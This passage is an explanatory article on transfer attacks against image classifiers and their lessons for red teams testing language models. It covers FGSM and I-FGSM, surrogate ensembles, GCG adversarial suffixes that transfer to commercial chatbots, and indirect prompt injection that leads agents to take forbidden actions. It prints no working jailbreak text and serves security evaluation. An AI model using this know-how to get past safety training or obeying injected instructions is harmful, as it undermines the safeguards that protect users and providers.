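# Transfer attacks on image classifiers and what they teach red teams testing language models

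## What a transfer attack is

In a transfer attack, the attacker develops an attack on one machine learning model, called the surrogate, whose internals they can inspect, and then tries it on another, called the target, whose internals are hidden. The attack quite often still works. Researchers saw this in image classifiers in 2013, and most of what they have learned about it since comes from image classifiers too. It now matters to people who test language models because many widely used models are reachable only through a website or a programming interface, while many others are free to download. A tester can build attacks on the downloadable models and see which attacks also work on the restricted ones.

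### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier is a function from images to labels. Its input is a long list of numbers giving the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel, usually as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Its output is a list of probabilities, one for each possible class (such as "ostrich" or "washer"), and the class with the highest probability is the predicted label. The classifier computes these probabilities through layers of simple arithmetic, and the numbers that determine this arithmetic are the model's weights.

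Training sets the weights using a loss function, which measures how wrong the model is on an image whose label is known. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $J(x, y) = -\log p(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the image, $y$ is its correct class, and $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives that class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Training repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

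An attacker can use the same calculation but hold the weights fixed and take the gradient with respect to the pixels. Each slope in this gradient is the rate at which the model's error would grow if one pixel became slightly brighter. Anyone who has the weights can compute all of these slopes with about as much computation as a single training step on that image.

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and gradients, and a black-box attacker does not. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) classifies black-box attacks for its benchmark by what they use from the target. Some search using the target's output scores, and some using only its final label. Transfer attacks use neither, and need no contact with the target until the attack is ready.

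The attacker wants an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. An attack is untargeted if any wrong output will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that succeed under a stated rule. With images, a person should still be able to see clearly what the altered picture shows. Researchers enforce this with a perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$ (epsilon), which is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. A budget of 16/255 lets each value rise or fall by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept most of their experiments at or below that size because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all. The budget is only a proxy for whether a person would be fooled, but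 a computer can check it.

### One step or many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a very cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

Here $x^{adv}$ is the adversarial example, $x$ the original image, $y$ its correct class and $J$ the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ is taken with respect to the pixel values, and $\mathrm{sign}$ replaces each positive entry with +1 and each negative entry with −1. So every pixel value moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss.

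Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that such small changes do so much damage because their effects add up across many pixels. In a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values whose weights have average size $m$, moving every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$. For a fixed budget $\epsilon$, the shift grows with $n$, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Neural networks are not weighted sums, but their designers deliberately make them behave fairly linearly because that makes them easier to train. In one demonstration, changing pixel values by no more than the smallest step in an 8-bit image altered the label that GoogLeNet, a well-known classifier of the time, gave to a photograph.

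FGSM relies on the gradient at the original image, but the gradient may have changed by the time every pixel has moved by the full budget. To address this, Kurakin and colleagues introduced a method in their physical-world study that takes many small steps and computes a new gradient at each. They called it the basic iterative method, but most later papers call it I-FGSM.

$$x_0^{adv} = x, \qquad x_{t+1}^{adv} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x_t^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y)\big)\Big\}$$

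The subscript $t$ counts the steps, and $\alpha$ is the size of each step. $\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}$ moves any pixel value that is more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to the edge of that budget, and keeps every value between 0 and 255. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the budget is 16/255 and the attack takes ten steps of 1.6/255, so a pixel that moves in the same direction at every step ends exactly at the edge of the budget.

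### How researchers found transfer

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). For each image, they searched for the smallest perturbation that would change a network's answer, then gave the altered image to other networks. One experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They split its 60,000 training images in half, trained a network on each half, and built adversarial examples that fooled the first network every time.

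The second network misclassified 5.9% of those examples, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. The researchers then enlarged the same perturbations, without changing their direction, from an average size of about 0.06 to 0.1 (pixel values run from 0 to 1). The second network's error rate rose to 43%, while random noise of that size caused 2.7%. The smallest perturbation that fools one network is usually too small to fool another, but enlarging it in the same direction makes it much more likely to.

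Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a perturbation can fool a model if it points roughly along the gradient and is large enough. When they varied a perturbation's size but kept its direction, the model gave wrong answers over long, unbroken ranges of sizes. Models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a perturbation that points the right way for one model will often do so for another. Szegedy and colleagues had suspected that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets, individually improbable but scattered densely among ordinary images. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected this explanation because it doesn't show why two separately trained networks would have pockets in the same places.

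The same account also implies that models should tend to agree on *which* wrong answer to give. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues built adversarial examples on a deep network and gave them to a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, the linear classifier gave the same wrong class as the deep network 84.6% of the time. A third model, made of units that respond only near particular points and therefore much less linear, matched the deep network in 54.3% of such cases. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that linearity does not explain every mistake that models share.

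In the experiments so far, the researchers had trained both models themselves and could inspect either. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked a model they could only query. They uploaded MNIST to MetaMind, a company that trained and hosted classifiers automatically, and got back a digit classifier that had 94.97% accuracy and returned only labels. To make a surrogate, they first had the hosted model label 150 digit images. They trained their own network on those labels, shifted the images in directions to which that network was sensitive, and sent the new images to MetaMind for labelling. They repeated this for several rounds. MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the FGSM examples they built on the surrogate.

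They repeated the experiment starting from 100 digits drawn by hand on a laptop trackpad. The resulting surrogate classified only 67% of the MNIST test digits correctly, but 78.72% of its adversarial examples still fooled the target. Both experiments allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, nearly five times the 16/255 limit common in later work. Digits stay legible under changes that large because each pixel is effectively either ink or paper, but the success rates can't be compared directly with those for photographs.

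The surrogate can be a different kind of model from the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) in several cases used logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, as the surrogate. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the adversarial examples built on it and a decision tree misclassified 87.42%, although both work on quite different principles from logistic regression. Neural networks misclassified a smaller share. With 800 queries to train the surrogate, the same approach made a classifier hosted by Amazon misclassify 96.19% of the altered inputs and one hosted by Google 88.94%.

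In a strict transfer attack, the attacker uses an existing surrogate and doesn't query the target while building the attack. The attacks on hosted models are hybrids because the attackers queried the target to train the surrogate.

### The stronger attack transfers worse

When a surrogate stands in for the target, the natural plan is to attack the surrogate as hard as possible. Wang and colleagues tested this in a benchmark published in February 2026. They used ResNet-50, a common classifier, to build adversarial examples from 1,000 photographs, then tried them on seven other models with no special defenses.

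| Model | FGSM (one step) | I-FGSM (ten steps) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | 49.2% | 99.6% |
| VGG-16 | 54.6% | 36.5% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 48.2% | 33.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8% | 17.7% |
| Swin | 19.4% | 15.7% |
| Visformer | 18.7% | 14.4% |
| PiT | 14.1% | 11.7% |
| ViT | 11.9% | 7.5% |

Ten-step I-FGSM fools the surrogate almost every time, while one-step FGSM fails about half the time. On every other model in the table, FGSM does better. It fools Inception-v3 32.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for I-FGSM. FGSM even fools VGG-16 slightly more often than it fools the surrogate.

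The usual explanation is that an attack can overfit its surrogate, much as a model can overfit its training data. An overfitted model has learned accidental details of that data along with the general pattern, so it does badly on new data. The direction of an attack's first step depends largely on what the surrogate has in common with other classifiers. Each later step starts from a point chosen to suit this one surrogate and follows local bumps and bends in its loss that there is no reason to expect in another model. The loss on the surrogate keeps rising, but much of that increase does not carry over to other models.

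*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) had already reported that the attacks that most reliably fooled the surrogate transferred least. The paper mentioned overfitting as one possible reason but did not pursue it. It also reasoned that if the strongest attacks do not transfer, models whose weights stay secret have some protection. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) argued that FGSM "underfits" the surrogate and I-FGSM "overfits" it, and looked for a method in between. Methods designed to reduce overfitting, such as momentum (a running sum of past gradients that steadies each step) and input diversity (randomly resizing and padding the image before each gradient), do improve transfer. This weakens the protection that secret weights offer, and it is probably the best evidence that the overfitting diagnosis is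 right.

FGSM usually transfers better than I-FGSM, but not always. Dong and colleagues tested four ordinary classifiers against one another, and FGSM transferred better in ten of the twelve surrogate-target pairs. In the other two, the target was Inception-v3, the surrogates were closely related to it, and I-FGSM did better (35.8% against 32.7%, and 37.8% against 32.6%). This roughly fits the overfitting explanation, since a closely related target shares more of the surrogate's peculiarities, but two cases are limited evidence.

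The gap between the two attacks also depends on which images one counts. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues tested attacks among four Inception models. Of the images that fooled the surrogate, 47–59% of those made with FGSM also fooled another model, compared with 30–46% of those made with the iterated attack. When they counted every altered image, whether or not it fooled the surrogate, the gap nearly disappeared, with ranges of 45–55% and 40–51%. The iterated attack fools the surrogate more often, so more of its images might transfer. Classifiers of this type also get roughly a fifth of unaltered ImageNet photographs wrong, and those errors raise both figures.

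An attack's success on the surrogate is a poor guide to its success on the target. A tester who refines an attack until it works on the surrogate every time may make it less likely to work on the target.

### From images to language models

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its training text includes a good deal of objectionable material, which it can reproduce, so developers add safety training, a further stage that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before malicious people do. For language models, much of that work is looking for jailbreaks.

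For some years people wrote jailbreaks mostly by hand. Automatic search was routine for images but gave poor results on text. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) attributed this largely to text being discrete. An attacker can change a pixel value slightly in the direction of the gradient, but can only change a token by replacing it with a different one, and the gradient doesn't reliably predict the effect of such a large change.

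Zou and colleagues got around this with an adversarial suffix, a string found by automatic search and added to a request to stop the model from refusing. Their search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to shortlist, for each position in the suffix, replacement tokens that look likely to make the model begin its response by agreeing. It then tests a random selection of these replacements on the model, keeps the one that works best, and repeats.

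GCG got Vicuna, a model with public weights, to produce the exact target text in 88 of 100 cases. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that differs mainly in considering only one position at a time, succeeded in 25, and two other automatic methods succeeded in none.

The suffix plays the same role as the perturbation in an image attack, but the two differ in some ways. There is no $\epsilon$, and the user's request stays unchanged. The added string is in plain view, so the attacker limits its length but doesn't try to hide it. Success is also harder to establish. With a classifier, it is enough to check whether the answer matches the correct label, but a person or another model has to read a chatbot's response to decide whether it actually does what the request asked.

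GCG resembles I-FGSM in that both are many-step searches that follow the gradients of a model the attacker holds, so GCG can also overfit to that model. But Zou and colleagues searched for a single suffix that worked on many requests and on three open models at once. The resulting suffixes also worked, at very uneven rates, on commercial chatbots whose weights they did not have.

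## Deciding what a transfer test can show

A transfer test suits a tester who has the weights of some models but cannot, or prefers not to, query the target while building the attack. The target may be unreleased, or its provider may log suspicious requests and close accounts. Some real attackers face similar limits. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) argued that no attack using queries alone had yet produced a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different requests, for large commercial models. An attacker who wanted one would have to build it on open models and hope that it transferred. The attacker's chances should be better if a company made the target by fine-tuning a public model, which means training its weights further. *One Leak Away* (2025) studied this case, in which the attacker has a model closely related to the target.

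### Transfer tests, query attacks and human testers

A tester who can query the target has stronger options, because each answer can guide the next attempt. In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) modified GCG so that it uses a surrogate to shortlist candidate strings and the target's output probabilities to choose among them. They tried to make models output exact harmful strings. Attacks that used only a surrogate failed on all four surrogate-target pairs they tested. With queries and a Vicuna surrogate, they got a smaller Vicuna model to output 38.8% of the strings.

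Against a version of GPT-3.5, the query attack produced 79.6% of the target strings for at most ten cents each, although 28% came from the starting prompt before any search. The surrogate had no safety training, so it had no refusals to overcome and would have been useless for a pure transfer attack. The method depends on what the provider's interface reveals, and OpenAI's interface change in March 2024 made the necessary probabilities much more expensive to recover.

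Human testers can outperform automated attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defenses with attacks adapted to each one. On a subset of the tasks, an automated search that queried the target succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. More than 500 people took part, so the comparison is between a large group and a single program. Human testers need very little access to the model, but *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) noted that the cost makes large-scale human testing rare outside industry.

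A transfer test is usually the weakest of these methods at finding flaws, but it needs few resources and little contact with the target. A tester who has query access and wants to know how bad the target's weaknesses are should query the target directly.

### What success and failure prove

If a transferred attack works, the target has a weakness, however crude the surrogate was. This assumes that the target refuses the same request without the attack and that the judge scored the response correctly. The success rate is a lower bound on the target's vulnerability, because an attacker with more time or access might do better.

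Failure is much harder to interpret than success. The target may be robust, or the surrogate may have been too different from it. The suffixes that Zou and colleagues built on open models succeeded on about 46% of requests to GPT-4 but only 2% of requests to Claude. A failed attack may also have been weak, or it may have overfitted its surrogate, which *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) identified as a reason jailbreaks fail to transfer. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found that transfer depends on both the attack's strength on the surrogate and the similarity of the two models, so a lack of either can cause failure.

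A failed transfer test can be misleading, as a public competition on indirect prompt injection showed. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in an email, file or web page that an AI agent will read. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, collected about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models, then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A tester who had developed attacks on Qwen3 VL would have found nothing wrong with Opus, yet participants who attacked Opus directly broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. Attacks that had broken Opus worked 44–81% of the time on the other models. Participants could adapt a successful attack from one model to another, which may have inflated the transfer rates but doesn't affect the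 zero rate from Qwen3 VL to Opus.

A good attack can also fail by chance. Many attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same model the attacks had originally broken. Even for the Claude and GPT models, they report only that at least half worked again. One failed attempt with an attack is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't transfer.

A short calculation shows how much depends on the quality of the test. Let $w$ be the probability, before the test, that the target has a certain weakness, and let $s$ be the probability that the test would reveal the weakness if it were there. Assume that the test never reports a weakness that doesn't exist. If every attack fails, then

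$$P(\text{weak} \mid \text{all attacks fail}) = \frac{w(1-s)}{w(1-s) + (1-w)}$$

If a weakness is initially as likely as not ($w = 0.5$), a test with $s = 0.9$ lowers its probability to about 9%, but a test with $s = 0.1$ lowers it only to about 47%.

One way to estimate $s$ is to run the attack on cases where a solution is known to exist. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, did this with GPT-2, an early language model. They used brute force to find inputs that made the model produce a rare token, then tested whether automated attacks could find any input with the same effect. The best attack, ARCA, succeeded in 11.1% of cases, and in only 30.6% when it could change ten times as many tokens.

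ARCA had also done badly against Vicuna, getting it to produce toxic text at most 8% of the time. Carlini and colleagues concluded that the attacks were too weak to tell a robust model from a fragile one, and conjectured that a better search would succeed. GCG appeared the following month and usually got Vicuna to produce the exact target text. The two tasks differ, but calling Vicuna robust because of the earlier failures would clearly have been a mistake.

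The equivalent control for a transfer test is a model that has a known weakness and was not used to build the attacks. It should be about as hard to break as the target. The attacks from Qwen3 VL worked 25–64% of the time on the more vulnerable models, so using one of those as the control would have made the test look sensitive even though it could find nothing in Opus. Results on open-weight models can also understate an attack's effectiveness. *PHANTOM* (2026) ran a fixed set of image-and-text attacks on fifteen models, and one attack was especially effective against two models but less effective against the open-weight ones.

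### Commercial image services

Low average success can also reflect badly chosen attacks. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested image-recognition services run by Google, Amazon (AWS), Baidu and Alibaba (Aliyun). They combined different surrogates, training data and attack algorithms into 180 settings and made 36,000 adversarial images. The table gives average results for object recognition. Its last column comes from a separate experiment that used no gradients. The researchers moved every pixel value up or down at random by 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale, redrawing the noise up to 1,000 times and stopping if it fooled the surrogate.

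| Service | Correct class missing | Surrogate's wrong class returned | Correct class missing, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

The noise did better than the average attack on every service. Several of the algorithms look for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, which is usually too small to fool another model, as Szegedy and colleagues found with digits. A tester should therefore run a noise control of the same size. Without one, a successful attack still proves a weakness, but it doesn't show that the surrogate's gradients helped.

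Success rates depended heavily on the attack algorithm. Mao and colleagues estimated by regression that, for attacks built on VGG-16, FGSM would fool Google's service about 45% of the time and CW2, a much stronger white-box attack, about 23%. Someone who had tried only CW2 would have thought the service considerably safer than it was. The researchers warn against using their numbers to rank the services, since they tested only ten object classes and had to match the services' labels to those classes by hand.

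Later attacks have been much more successful against commercial models that accept images and answer in text. An earlier method had a 22% success rate on Google's Bard. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reported success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026) showed an altered picture of a panda that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described as a dog. Its method is guided by model responses, so it may not be a strict transfer attack.

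### How language models change the problem

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that attacks and defenses are harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than for image classifiers. Five of the differences they discuss affect transfer tests.

Text is made of discrete tokens, while pixel values vary almost continuously, so a search over text is more likely to miss an attack that exists. Carlini and colleagues' text attacks mostly failed against Vicuna. They also attacked a separate set of open models that accept images, and altered images made every model they tried produce toxic text in 100% of cases. They did not tightly limit how much the images could change, but small changes were enough.

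Attackers also have more freedom with language models than with image classifiers. An image attack needs a perturbation budget because the correct answer depends on the picture. If someone replaces a cat with a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is correct. A language model that should never give instructions for a bomb should withhold them whatever the input, so there is no similar reason to limit the input. Researchers can try role-play, long conversations or meaningless strings, and no test covers them all. Two success rates may also be hard to compare because the attackers had different amounts of freedom.

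A person or another model has to judge whether a language model's response is harmful, and both make mistakes. Rando and colleagues point out that many automated judges count any response other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it contains nothing harmful.

Researchers can download an image classifier and test the same weights for years. The provider of a hosted language model can change it without notice, so a second test a month later may measure a different model. The provider can also filter the model's inputs and outputs. If an attack fails, the model may have complied and a filter may have blocked the answer. The filter has then protected the provider's system, but the tester learns little about the model.

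Some of these difficulties come from testing a commercial service and have little to do with language. Mao and colleagues also found it hard to define success when attacking image classifiers, because AWS ranked "sports" and "sphere" above "baseball" for a photograph of a baseball. A tester who targets a second open language model avoids two of the five difficulties, since the weights are fixed and there are no hidden filters, but the result then applies to a model that may be less well defended than the commercial one.

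Rando and colleagues conclude that progress has become harder to track, because a defense may look strong only because nobody has searched well enough for attacks. Among other replies, they consider the argument that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images, since a classifier must label guacamole as "guacamole" and never give a cat that label, whereas a language model can refuse ever to explain how to build explosives. They answer that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, which makes it difficult to say what the model must never do.

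A better reply is that newer models are measurably harder to attack. In Dziemian and colleagues' reruns, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Success was mostly measured objectively, because in 39 of the 41 scenarios a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action. The comparison somewhat favors Gemini 3 Pro, because the set included attacks chosen for having broken Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini 3 Pro was not in the competition.

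Rando and colleagues accept that models may be improving in the average case, but see little improvement in the worst case. The evidence on adaptive attacks supports them. The developers of MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, reported that a standard set of attacks worked 2% of the time, but Nasr and colleagues' adapted search succeeded 96% of the time in the same setting. A fixed set of attacks can show that one model resists those attacks better than another does, but neither it nor a transfer test can show how either model would do against an attacker who studies it and adapts.

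Rando and colleagues recommend that scientific work focus on narrower problems with precise rules. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) is one attempt to give text attacks a limit similar to the perturbation budget for image attacks. It limits how improbable a jailbreak's wording can be, based on how often short word sequences occur. Attacks built on Llama-2-7B under this limit still transferred to GPT models and to the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. The limit makes attacks easier to compare, but a real attacker has no reason to stay within it.

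### Is a jailbreak untargeted or targeted?

In image research, transfer depends heavily on whether the attacker will accept any wrong answer or needs a specific one. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes a basic attack on four convolutional networks at once and tests it on four vision transformers, classifiers with a different internal design. The table compares this attack with two more elaborate methods, MBA, which attacks many sampled versions of a surrogate, and L2T, which is built on ResNet-50 alone and transforms the image before computing each gradient.

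| Attack and goal | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic ensemble, any wrong class | 32.2% | 52.6% | 67.5% | 65.3% | 54.4% |
| Basic ensemble, chosen class | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| MBA, any wrong class | 53.7% | 60.7% | 87.3% | 82.1% | 71.0% |
| MBA, chosen class | 14.8% | 27.1% | 68.5% | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| L2T, chosen class | 41.5% | 75.3% | 93.6% | 84.3% | 73.7% |

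The basic attack's success rate falls from 54.4% to 0.6% when it must produce a chosen class, even though the targeted version takes 300 steps and the untargeted version takes ten. With 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any of the 999 wrong ones, while a targeted attack needs one in particular. The untargeted figures also count any photographs that the transformers would have misclassified without an attack. Better methods close much of the gap, so a tester who relies on the basic method would miss nearly all of the targeted transfer that is possible.

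A simple transfer test has a fair chance of finding a weakness if jailbreaks behave like untargeted attacks, but if they behave like targeted ones, a failed test is almost no evidence that the model is safe. Hayase and colleagues treat getting a model to comply with a request as the untargeted case and getting it to produce an exact harmful string as the targeted one. In their tests, pure transfer never produced the exact strings, whereas Zou and colleagues' transferred suffixes often got GPT-4 to comply, which fits the pattern seen in image classifiers.

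Testers can reasonably treat compliance as an untargeted goal. A model faced with a harmful request either refuses or complies, and the request already specifies the answer, so an attack needs to do little more than stop the refusal. Carlini and colleagues also found that a model that begins with harmful text keeps producing it without further help from the attacker.

However, a choice between two outcomes can still be hard to influence. Mao and colleagues also attacked classifiers that labelled faces as male or female, where any error gives the attacker the intended label. The attacks succeeded only about 3% to 12% of the time on average, depending on the service and the direction of the error.

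The opposite argument is that the attacker's goal looks more like a targeted one, because correct, usable instructions are a small part of everything a model might say. A model can stop refusing and still give a vague or mistaken answer. The comparison is imperfect, because many different wordings would serve the attacker equally well and a capable model can supply the details itself, whereas an image attack has to build the evidence for its chosen class into the pixels.

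In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found evidence that needlessly precise targets hurt transfer. GCG aims for a fixed opening sentence, even if the model would begin a harmful answer differently. When they removed this mismatch and stopped scoring the last words of the sentence, average success on seven target models rose from 18.4% to 50.3%. Removing the mismatch alone raised the average to 44.8%, while relaxing only the final words lowered it to 14.1%. Success on the surrogate also rose, from 31.5% to 85.2%, so part of the improvement in transfer may come from a stronger attack.

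An attack with a specific goal can still transfer if people can put that goal into words. Most of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios required an agent to take one particular action, yet the attacks that had broken Opus still transferred widely. People wrote those attacks in ordinary language, whereas Hayase and colleagues relied on optimized text for their exact strings.

Getting a chatbot to stop refusing is closer to an untargeted attack, while using an optimized suffix to make it produce an exact string is closer to a targeted one. Eliciting a useful harmful answer falls somewhere between the two. A tester should choose one of these goals before building the attack and report success only for that goal, because a model that never produces the exact string may still comply with many of the requests.

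## Choosing surrogate models

An attack that overfits its surrogate relies on details of that model that the target doesn't share. The usual cure for overfitting is more training data, which in a transfer attack means more surrogates. The attacker adjusts an image until it fools the surrogates, then tries it on a target that wasn't used in the adjusting. An image that fools ten quite different surrogates is probably exploiting something they have in common rather than a quirk of one model, and the target may have it too.

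Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, put this into an equation for targeted attacks. The attacker would like an image with the lowest possible average loss over every classifier the target might be. Nobody can compute that average, so the attacker settles for the average over $T$ surrogates:

$$\min_{x^{adv}} \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} J_i(x^{adv}, y^*)$$

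Here $J_i$ is the loss of surrogate $i$, and $y^*$ is the class that the attacker wants. As before, no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$.

Liu and colleagues prove that if the $T$ surrogates were independent random draws from all those possible classifiers, and some further conditions held, the altered image would approach the best possible one at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$. Its average loss would approach the lowest possible average at a rate of $1/T$, so doubling the number of surrogates would halve the excess loss. Real surrogates are not independent draws, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and most public classifiers learned from the same ImageNet photographs. Extra training data helps little if it consists of near-duplicates or looks nothing like the test data, and the same should hold for extra surrogates.

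### Three ways to combine surrogates

A surrogate ensemble is a set of surrogates that one attack uses at the same time. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities, and the loss depends on the probability of one class. To combine the surrogates, the attacker must choose which of these three quantities to average. Wang and colleagues credit the first ensemble attack, which averages probabilities, to Yanpei Liu and colleagues, who presented it in 2017. They credit averaging logits and averaging losses to Dong and colleagues' 2018 conference paper on momentum.

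Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, write out what a targeted attack minimizes in each case:

| What the attacker averages | Quantity to minimize |
|---|---|
| Probabilities | $-\log \sum_i w_i \, p_i(y^* \mid x^{adv})$ |
| Logits | $J\big(\sum_i w_i \, z_i(x^{adv}),\, y^*\big)$ |
| Losses | $\sum_i w_i \, J_i(x^{adv}, y^*)$ |

The weights $w_i$ add up to 1, $p_i$ is the probability from surrogate $i$, and $z_i$ is its list of logits. Plain averaging sets every weight to $1/T$.

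Whether an attacker averages the surrogates' probabilities, losses or logits affects which surrogate the attack concentrates on. For example, if surrogate A already gives the attacker's target class a probability of 0.99 and surrogate B gives it 0.0001, raising B's probability tenfold, to 0.001, barely changes the average probability (from 0.49505 to 0.4955) but reduces the average loss from 4.61 to 3.46. Averaging losses therefore steers a targeted attack towards the surrogate it hasn't yet fooled. Averaging logits gives more influence to surrogates whose logits happen to be large.

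Cai and colleagues mostly tested targeted attacks and got the best results by averaging the surrogates' losses. This method also works for models that don't output a probability for each class, such as object detectors. It is less suited to untargeted attacks, which try to raise the loss on the correct class, because a surrogate that is already badly wrong can keep raising the average loss while another surrogate still classifies the image correctly.

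### How success grows with the number of surrogates

Most earlier ensemble attacks used only a handful of surrogates. Liu and colleagues collected 64, ranging from AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, to vision transformers. They drew random sets of up to 64 and used each set to alter 100 photographs so that a classifier would label them as a cat, car, ship, deer or bird. They changed each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its full range. Then they tested the altered photographs on seven classifiers whose architectures differed from those of the surrogates.

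The success rate rose in a roughly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of surrogates:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = a \log T + C$$

Because $\log 1 = 0$, $C$ is the success rate with one surrogate. The slope $a$ measures how much the success rate rises when the attacker multiplies the number of surrogates by a fixed factor. Liu and colleagues found that, for a given class chosen by the attacker, $a$ depended only on the target's architecture, while $C$ also varied with the attack's settings. They saw the same trend against defended classifiers and against models that take both images and text.

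In an invented example, an attack succeeds 20% of the time with one surrogate and 50% with eight. Going from one to eight takes three doublings, so each doubling adds 10 points. Going from eight to 64 takes three more, so the formula predicts 80%. The first 10 points require one extra surrogate, and the last 10 require 32. The formula must eventually fail, since it gives 110% at 512 surrogates. Untargeted attacks get close to 100% so easily that Liu and colleagues had to cut the perturbation budget to 2/255 to see the trend.

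Extrapolating in this way is risky. The mean squared error of the fitted curves was 0.0023 to 0.0040 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a typical measurement was about 5 or 6 percentage points off the curve. Results with few surrogates also varied a good deal depending on which models were drawn. In the example, the prediction for 64 surrogates is twice the rate at eight minus the rate at one. If both measurements were off by 5 points in opposite directions, the prediction could be anywhere from 65% to 95%. A tester who uses the formula should measure several random sets of surrogates at each size.

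Large ensembles also have a drawback, because the surrogates' gradients point in different directions and cancel more as an attacker averages more of them. If the gradients had equal lengths and unrelated directions, the average of 64 would typically be one-eighth as long as any one of them. Liu and colleagues measured the average gradient for up to 30 surrogates and found that it shrank towards zero with MI-FGSM, which is I-FGSM with momentum.

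They therefore used an attack called CWA, which favors steps on which the surrogates' gradients agree, and combined it with random changes to the image. They argue that the straight-line trend appears only with methods that reduce the conflict between gradients. But plain averaging with MI-FGSM also succeeded more often as the ensemble grew, despite the conflict. MI-FGSM rescales its gradient and uses only the signs of the result, so a short average gradient doesn't make the steps smaller, though it may make their direction less reliable.

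More surrogates also take more computation. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, altering one image took 2.4 seconds with four surrogates, 9.6 with ten and 18 with twenty.

### Does it help to weight surrogates unequally?

Wang and colleagues conclude from their 2026 benchmark that averaging surrogates with equal weights works less well than adjusting the weights or making the gradients more consistent. Of the four methods they cite, AdaEA and SMER change the weights during the attack, SVRE uses the differences between the surrogates' gradients to steady their average, and CWA searches for steps on which the gradients agree.

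The benchmark's ensemble attacks use four convolutional networks as surrogates, so the relevant test is their success rate on the four vision transformers. The table gives the mean rate across those transformers, calculated from the benchmark's results. The last column gives the benchmark's own average, which also includes the four convolutional networks and five defenses.

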